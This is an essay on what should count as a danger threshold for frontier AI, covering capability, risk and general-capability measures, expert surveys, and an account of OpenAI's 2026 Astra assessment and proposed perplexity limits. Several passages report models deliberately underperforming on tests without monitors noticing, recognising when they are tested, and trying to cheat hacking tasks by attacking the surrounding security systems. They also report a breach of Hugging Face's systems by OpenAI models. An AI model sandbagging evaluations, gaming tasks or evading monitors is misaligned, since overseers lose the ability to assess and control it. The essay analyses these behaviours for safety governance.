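# What should mark the threshold of dangerous AI: capability, unpredictability or goals of its own

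## What is a danger threshold, and what must it do?

A danger threshold for artificial intelligence is a level of some property at which an AI system calls for stronger precautions or a halt. Aviation and nuclear power have used comparable limits for decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, began publishing theirs in 2023. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, record that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The promise did not specify what to measure, so companies could use the model's capabilities, estimates of its risk, the safeguards themselves or the setting in which they release it.

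People who agree that some AI systems would be dangerous disagree about which property should mark the threshold. Some choose capability, and consider a system dangerous once it can do enough damage, whoever directs it. Others choose unpredictability, and think the danger begins where even well-informed people cannot foresee what a system will be able to do, or how it will act or fail. Still others look to the system's goals, and consider it dangerous when it pursues goals nobody gave it or is hostile to humans. These tests can give different results for the same model. A model that could design a pathogen, but only ever did what its users asked, would be dangerous by the capability test but not by the goals test, and the reverse would be true of a weak model pursuing odd goals of its own.

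### What a threshold is for

Some of the disagreement probably arises because people want the threshold to do different jobs. It can be a warning that prompts closer scrutiny. It can be a gate that holds back development or release until safeguards are in place. Or it can trigger a legal duty, such as reporting to a regulator, whatever the developer thinks of the model.

Which measure suits a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure and developers can forecast it early, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and never to decide whether a model may be released.

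Experts draw similar distinctions. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for acting on capability thresholds fell as the action became more drastic, averaging 1.21 for requiring extra safeguards, 0.79 for deciding whether to release a system, and 0.50 for deciding whether to pause development. Respondents were more willing to pause development over "red lines" (0.93), which the survey defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

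So a property may be good enough for a warning but unsuitable for a gate. A false warning wastes a few weeks of testing, while a gate that closes wrongly holds up a useful product. A legal duty also has to withstand challenges from a company's lawyers.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A locksmith can open most front doors in a few minutes, which is a capability. Whether she opens doors without being asked depends on her propensity, which is what she tends to do when she could act in several ways. If she has left her picks at home, she opens nothing, however skilled or dishonest she is, because she lacks the affordance, the thing in her surroundings that would let her act.

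An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task, good tools and good prompts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses email to illustrate affordances, the actions that a system's tools and access make possible. A model may be able to write to strangers and persuade them, but it cannot do so until someone connects it to a mail system. Access to cloud accounts is more worrying, because a model that can create accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own privileges.

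It seems safer to base a threshold on the affordances a model could plausibly get, such as internet access, and to count its isolation as a safeguard that can fail. A powerful model on a sealed computer can do little harm today, but its owner can connect it to the internet in an afternoon without changing the model. The *Playbook* adds that future systems might talk poorly informed users into granting more access.

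A capability threshold can be a single line, but a threshold for a propensity may need both a lower and an upper limit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) assumes that more of a capability always means more success. With many propensities, both too little and too much can spoil the result. A locksmith with no caution lets burglars into other people's houses, and one with far too much refuses to help a customer who has locked herself out.

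A model that refrains from something harmful may be unwilling to do it or merely unable, and testers can confuse the two when a test mixes hard situations with easy ones. Good behaviour from a weak model is therefore only limited evidence that a stronger successor will behave well.

Concern about unassigned goals or hostility is about propensity. Unpredictability is harder to classify because it depends partly on the system, which may behave erratically, and partly on observers, who may lack the theory or data to foresee what it will do. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, republished by the Future of Life Institute, lists both unreliable performance and power-seeking among propensities. This covers erratic behavior but not observers' lack of theory or data.

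### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A dangerous system does not by itself make a disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign stands loosely for interaction. Hazard is the source of danger, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. In their car crash example, a driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt.

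For a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, the hazard is the model and its skill. Exposure depends on who can use the model and which computers it can reach. Vulnerability depends on how many of those computers run unpatched software. A hospital that updates its systems every week faces less risk from the same model than one that updates them every year.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the formula by dividing by the ability to cope with an accident and recover from it. They think strong AI may differ from cars and chemical plants in this respect, because if people lost control of such a system, their ability to cope might be zero and the fraction would have no upper limit.

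The competing answers about which property should mark the threshold all concern the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of hazards from strong AI has separate entries for weaponization, emergent functionality (abilities or goals that appear unexpectedly) and power-seeking. A threshold on any of these leaves out the other parts of the risk formula, exposure and vulnerability, which can raise the risk from a model even if the model doesn't change, for instance when more criminals get hold of it. The practical argument for still putting the threshold on the system is that a developer can test a model before release, whereas exposure and vulnerability depend on thousands of other people and keep changing afterwards.

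### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The alternative is to put the limit on the risk itself. Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. A risk threshold sets the level above which risk is too high. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

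A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. It does not measure how likely an attack is.

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, think risk thresholds are right in principle because they concern the harm people care about. They also let a company compare cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, so that it does not guard heavily against the smaller danger. And if a company sets a limit in advance, it is harder for it to decide that the risk is acceptable after all once a product is ready.

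Nobody can estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to count, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A company that has to stay under a risk limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Test results for capabilities are much less uncertain. The advice is therefore to set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those.

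The step in the middle needs a risk model, an account of how a capability leads to harm. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose society will accept an added risk of one in 10,000 per year that somebody carries out a certain kind of attack. Five groups try each year, and without AI each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. Each group's chance could then rise by two in 100,000, to three in 100,000, before the added risk passed the limit. The capability threshold is therefore the level of help that triples a group's chance of success, and testers can look for it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. If ten groups were trying, each group's chance could only double, so the capability threshold would have to be lower even if the models stayed the same.

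The example also shows that any error in a risk estimate carries over to the capability threshold based on it. Despite this weakness, the scheme gives experts time to argue about the estimate before any particular release depends on it. Koessler and colleagues accept the limitation and want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them.

Other experts are only partly convinced. In the survey, which Schuett also led, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds scored 0.56, and a strict rule against deploying any system over a risk threshold scored zero. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus".

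### What a good threshold needs

Whichever property it tracks, a threshold needs a definition clear enough that two teams testing the same model would agree on whether the model had crossed it. The definition need not be numerical. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave only mild support (0.62) to numerical thresholds and stronger support (1.42) to requiring a justification for thresholds.

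Outsiders must also be able to check a threshold. This had the highest score of all 98 statements (1.56). Outside checks are needed because conflicts of interest can influence the people who set thresholds, which was the statement with the second-highest score (1.54). A company that earns money from a pass is poorly placed to choose the limit and run the test honestly. The experts also wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46).

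A threshold must also be one whose crossing can be detected before harm occurs. A property that can be detected only in an accident may explain the accident, but it cannot serve as a threshold. Respondents strongly favoured checks before deployment (1.46) and showed less support for checks during training (0.83), which is a little surprising, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it.

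Finally, a threshold should be hard to game. Respondents agreed (1.20) that Goodhart's law applies, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a developer can train more efficiently and get a stronger model under the same compute limit. Unlike a bridge or a reactor, an AI system might also underperform on purpose when tested. Because methods of building and testing models change, respondents also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), which in the survey meant updated often.

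These demands conflict. Compute is easy to define and check but only indirectly related to harm. Risk is what a threshold is meant to limit, but nobody can measure it reliably. Capability falls between the two on both counts, which is much of its appeal. The survey cannot show whether any property meets all the demands at once. Its questions did not cover whether thresholds are the right tool, and some participants doubted that they are.

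### Missed dangers and false alarms

Even a well-chosen threshold will misclassify some models, and how many depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

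Only 9 of the 108 models the test flags are dangerous, or one in twelve, though most people would call the test 90% accurate. Harmless models are so much more common that a tenth of them far outnumber nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 90 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so half the flagged models would be dangerous.

The original test works well as a warning. Inspectors examine 108 models instead of 1,000, and those 108 include nine of the ten dangerous ones. As a gate, the test stops eleven harmless models for every dangerous one it stops, and it still lets one dangerous model through. The gate is worth having if missing a dangerous model does more harm than needlessly stopping eleven harmless ones.

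Suppose a stricter threshold catches all ten dangerous models but flags 30% of the harmless ones. It now stops 297 harmless models, so catching the last dangerous one adds 198 false alarms. That is almost certainly too many if the model might help someone commit fraud, but it could be well worth it if the model might help start a pandemic.

Koessler and colleagues think safety margins should grow as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulators have a formula for this, which requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

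## Why use dangerous capabilities as the trigger?

Most companies that publish danger thresholds state them as capabilities. In 2025, the research group METR compared twelve company safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

The argument for using dangerous capabilities as the trigger is that nobody can do serious harm without the ability to do it, whether a person acts with a model's help or the model acts by itself. A terrorist who cannot make a pathogen even with a chatbot's advice will not release one, and a model that cannot break into a bank's computers will not empty the accounts, whatever its goals. Before anyone gets hurt, testers can check for the ability by giving the model the task or a harmless imitation of it. They don't need to know why anyone would use the ability, so people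 who disagree about whether AI systems have goals can still agree on whether one broke into a test network.

The case for a capability trigger treats dangerous abilities as necessary for harm, though not sufficient. But a model may not need them to cause an accident. A clumsy model with access to a power station's controls could cause a blackout by mistake, and a hacking test would not flag it. A capability threshold catches only hazards from competence, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of risk assessment that also looks for hazards from incompetence.

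### From a threat to a pass mark

A general test for danger would be too vague to use, so developers start from a particular disaster and work back to something they can measure. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) was an early public account of how to do this. At the time, three companies had published detailed frameworks but had explained little about how they chose their thresholds. Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

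His "tripwires" are abilities that a developer commits in advance to respond to. If a model has one, specific safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. One of his examples concerns basic chemical and biological weapons. In the threat scenario, somebody with a college education, some time and money, but no specialist training produces and releases a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Few people have the expertise today, and very few of those want to use it. The tripwire is the ability to change this by giving an amateur advice as good as a human expert's, so that they have a substantial chance of success.

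Nobody can run that experiment, but testers could give amateurs laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, let some of them use the model, and restrict the others to search engines and textbooks. Karnofsky calls the hardest test that anyone could run in practice a "limit eval". Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use cheaper ones, such as written questions about laboratory methods. If a model fails a cheap test, that is good evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide an amateur through the work. If a model passes, that is only weak evidence about whether it is dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test.

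The pass mark is a matter of judgment. Karnofsky wanted to know whether amateurs with the model succeeded reasonably often and did better than those without it, and any exact figures he gave were only illustrations. The scenario also determines the safeguards. The model has to refuse to help even when users try to trick it, and the company has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft.

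Karnofsky's other candidates were:

- helping state programmes develop far more damaging weapons
- raising a middling state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting software flaws dramatically faster
- making professional persuasion much cheaper, for instance per vote changed
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He said fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. He also thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, though hacking later produced the most prominent test of the whole idea.

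### Pricing a cyberattack

Companies word their thresholds differently and often test them in private, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola and colleagues try to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share. For misuse they start from expected harm, the measure that Koessler and colleagues had recommended:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

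Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from ten kinds of attack, from phishing to sabotage of national infrastructure, first without AI and then with public access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's computers and demand payment, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume the model adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, so there are 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion more harm a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate about $500 billion in harm a year without AI and another $67.9 billion with the model.

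How much of this harm occurs depends on who can use the model:

| Access to the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it on the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | under $0.01 billion |

The calculation uses a limit of $1 billion, taken from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. To stay below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small incidents.

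Most of the paper's inputs are guesses, as it acknowledges. It sets the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they add up to $500 billion, an estimate that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has no measurements of how well vetting keeps criminals out. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated network, and the paper's alternative method, which multiplies the chances of each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. The paper also sets the benefits of AI for defence to zero, although almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, where it describes defensive AI as most mature. Removing all of those attacks still leaves about $18 billion of added harm, so the conclusion about public access still holds, but the favourable figure for vetted customers is much less certain.

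A model that always failed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion by this method, so most of the estimate does not depend on the ability being tested. The estimate therefore cannot be used to draw the line between a safe model and a dangerous one.

The proposed cyber threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. A model crosses the threshold if it completes all 32 steps even once using no more than 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten runs. In April, GPT-5.5 finished two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview finished six. No earlier model had finished any, and Anterola and colleagues think a change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is harder to dispute than a pass mark such as 5%.

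To guard against one lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the kind of interval it uses, a single success always meets that condition, so the safeguard does nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Companies would have to agree on the number of runs beforehand, which the proposal does require.

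### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, nobody has good data for any part of the formula. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers have almost nothing to count and cannot check a risk model against past cases.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. In a hypothetical case where an attacker already has an 80% chance of getting the planning right, perfect planning advice would raise the whole attack's chance of success by a quarter at most. If the same attacker has a 2% chance of getting through a difficult practical stage, help that raises this to 20% would make the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed. Language models so far help most with planning, where they already score near the top of the tests. A useful threshold has to measure how much AI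 helps at the stages where a lack of materials or hands-on skill stops most people.

Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with laboratory protocols come closest. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the threshold of two the company had set in advance. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. Outsiders also cannot repeat the trials.

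Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a threshold but cannot apply it. Experts would have to estimate how much a model helps at each difficult stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model might cross the threshold if it doubled the chance of success in the simulation's 90th-percentile case. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that companies accept. They also warn that biological design tools and automated laboratories are weakening the practical barriers, so people may not be able to rely on those barriers for long.

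### AI research and the speed of progress

The worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones, is that faster progress would make other dangers arrive before anyone had prepared for them. The research has no particular weapon or victim. There is no precedent for estimating the harm, so Anterola and colleagues use the speed of progress instead. Their threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

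This figure comes from reconciling the companies' definitions. Anthropic's threshold refers to doubling the rate of progress, which over a year adds an extra year of progress. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the usual speed for "several months". If that means three months, a company makes fifteen months of progress in three, which is also an extra year.

A composite index of benchmark scores is used to measure progress. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model the company had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4, but Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

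The measure has weaknesses. Progress could speed up because a company bought more chips, and a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. Anterola and colleagues reply to the first point that unusually fast progress calls for precautions whatever its cause. More seriously, the test could confirm an acceleration but is a poor early warning, because by the time it gives a result, the company has already made fifteen months of progress in three and has a new model that may speed things up further.

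### The Astra case

A capability threshold had visible consequences in August 2026. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had several days of internal test results and expert opinions, but no firm finding. Even so, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent.

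On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios (2026) said in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

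OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and it later linked the two-week pause to that incident. It is hard to say how long a delay the threshold alone would have caused.

The assessment ended on 1 September, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser that had opened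 a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. It made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI used other targets and methods, so both findings may be right. But much depends on what "hardened" and "many" mean, and OpenAI's published account gives only a few examples. Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance. Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled hard, but only 30% of those it had labelled medium.

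OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber functions. It reported that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into harmful hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold led to four weeks of extra work and a narrower release. This is how a threshold should work if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the decisive tests and judged its own safeguards.

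### Low scores and weak tests

A low score may mean that the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly and that it can do more than they saw. In the 32-step attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A rich attacker could spend more than the testers did. Developers also misjudge their own models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible for the breach because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

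A model might also underperform on a capability test on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. Testers had told it to evade the monitors, so this is evidence that it can hide its abilities, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, the finding weakens the claim that capability tests need no assumptions about a model's motives, because testers must at least assume that the model is trying to do well.

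The usual reply is to treat high and low scores differently, because completing an attack shows that a model is capable of it, while failing is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Developers should therefore apply safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did the same in 2025 when tests could not rule out that their models could help novices develop biological weapons.

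This leads to more false alarms, but it deals fairly well with lazy testing, because a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has a reason to test harder. It deals less well with a model that deliberately underperforms, because the developer may believe it has ruled the ability out if the model fails convincingly.

### Attack and defence

The skill that lets a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software also lets the software's supplier find and fix it. OpenAI sells its models for defensive cybersecurity, which it regards as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A rule that kept everyone from using Astra could leave flaws unfixed until someone else's model found them.

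Karnofsky accepted that models capable of hacking might help defenders at least as much as attackers, but did not think anyone could count on it, especially in the short run. A model can find a flaw in minutes or hours, while thousands of organisations may need weeks to install the fix. He suggested that developers whose model reaches a hacking tripwire should study how it affects both attackers and defenders before releasing it widely.

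A threshold can also trigger selective access, so that defenders get the strongest version first. That seems a good answer to the objection for a model on a company's own servers, but it fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the company cannot take them back. Selective access has drawbacks even where it works. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. The objection is also weaker for biological weapons, because teaching an amateur to make one has no obvious defensive use.

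### Capable systems that do no harm

Most AI systems with dangerous capabilities never cause a disaster. Leading models score about 52% on a practical virology test, compared with an average of about 22% for experts, but no wave of biological attacks has followed. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared teams planning simulated attacks with and without the language models then available, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Jackson and colleagues therefore want assessments to be based on risk models rather than on measures of capability alone.

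Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a threshold may be justified even if harm is unlikely. A town may limit how much petrol a shop can store even though most such shops never burn down. Safeguards may also explain part of the good record, and waiting for clear evidence of harm could mean acting only after the harm has happened. These are fair arguments for extra precautions, but much weaker ones for halting development, because they do not show that an attack is likely.

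A capability threshold also doesn't measure a model's propensity to misbehave. In the tests for *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra was the better hacker, and of the two, OpenAI classed only Astra as Critical.

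## Can one number mark when general capability has gone too far?

A list of dangerous skills only covers dangers that people have already thought of. Developers test models for hacking and for help with pathogens because people have worried about both for years. A new model could pass every test on the list and still have a harmful ability that nobody had imagined. When OpenAI published a chart of its models' general strength in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the chart's scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

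Some people therefore want to limit general capability, the broad ability that lets one system write software, prove theorems and plan experiments. Engineers can set a bridge's weight limit without knowing what the next lorry will carry, because they can calculate the load at which the bridge fails. Nobody can calculate the level of general capability at which AI becomes dangerous, and people don't agree on how to measure general capability. The main candidates are training compute, indices that combine many benchmark scores, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

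### Training compute

Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to train an ordinary language model by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts.

More efficient training has already weakened the measure by letting companies build stronger models under the same limit. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the state of the art, yet California and New York use 10²⁶ operations in law to identify frontier models.

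In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), argues that loss now reflects a model's abilities much better than compute does. He thinks a developer that did nothing to restrain its own research might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. Total computing power still matters a great deal, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on the size of a single run doesn't restrict those uses.

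### Scores pooled from many benchmarks

An index measures what a model can do instead of what went into it. The best-known one comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It borrows a method from school examinations, where pupils who sit different papers still need comparable marks. In simplified form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable marks if other models link the tests together.

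The units on Epoch's scale are arbitrary. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

An index can miss unforeseen abilities because it only includes abilities that somebody has written a test for. Abilities tend to improve together, though, so a model that gains ten points has probably also improved at things nobody measured. The index doesn't show what those things are, or whether ten points at the top of the scale mean as much as ten points lower down.

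The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 158.7 to 164.4, a range equal to about five months of progress. Scores depend on the choice of benchmarks too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which adds internal tests, so *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns against comparing its scores directly with public ones. Claude Fable 5 gets 162.5 from Epoch and 169.9 from Anthropic, so a limit of 165 would stop the model only under Anthropic's version.

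### Pretraining loss

A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, consists mostly of predicting the next token in a huge body of text. To measure the result, testers give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave the correct token a probability of 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower is better for both measures, and a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other.

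In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a common measure for the industry. He starts from the fact that a program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it only has to record where its predictions went wrong. A million tokens would take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better compressors on large amounts of data, and that later techniques mostly put it to use. If he is right, the loss should give some warning of new abilities before anyone knows what they are.

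Loss also has practical advantages. It can keep falling after benchmarks have become useless because models get nearly everything right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop earlier than if they waited to test the finished model.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal computer code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732.

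Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened in a few months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 published losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

That bend in the curve is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is partly an artefact, since newer models train more heavily on code and the test consists of code. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison between older and newer models, but that change can't explain an acceleration that began two years later.

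### The proposed common limits

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss enters a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. He also predicts that the main methods of checking a model's behaviour will get worse, and that models will more often notice when someone is testing or training them. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

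The window may be close. At the pace since February, a company starting from 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the older pace, it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

But Pachocki argues for the window by extrapolating from recent progress, which gives little indication of what sort of harm to expect there. By the formula above, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 47% to 50%. Those figures don't show whether the model gets better at chess or at virology. Pachocki accepts that loss is detached from the kind of test a developer could use to decide what to do.

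He proposes that companies agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He later told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point."

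A limit on general capability differs from the capability thresholds that companies already use. A model that reaches a hacking threshold needs safeguards against hacking. With a general limit, nobody knows which safeguard the next model will need, so companies have to improve oversight of AI in general before going further. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, companies will either stay at the limit for a long time or settle for an easier milestone.

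On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested Pachocki's perplexity as the measure. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

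Perplexity is an odd fit for such a limit because no point on its scale is known to represent human ability. People don't write programs by assigning probabilities to every possible next token, and someone bad at that could still be an excellent programmer. Somebody would have to work out which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over humans, and at what tasks. The limit would also need to be enforced, and The Rupture Brief points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

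### Four models that loss puts in the wrong order

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models and explaining why he thought loss made a poor limit. He considers it an excellent research tool, but his main objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models.

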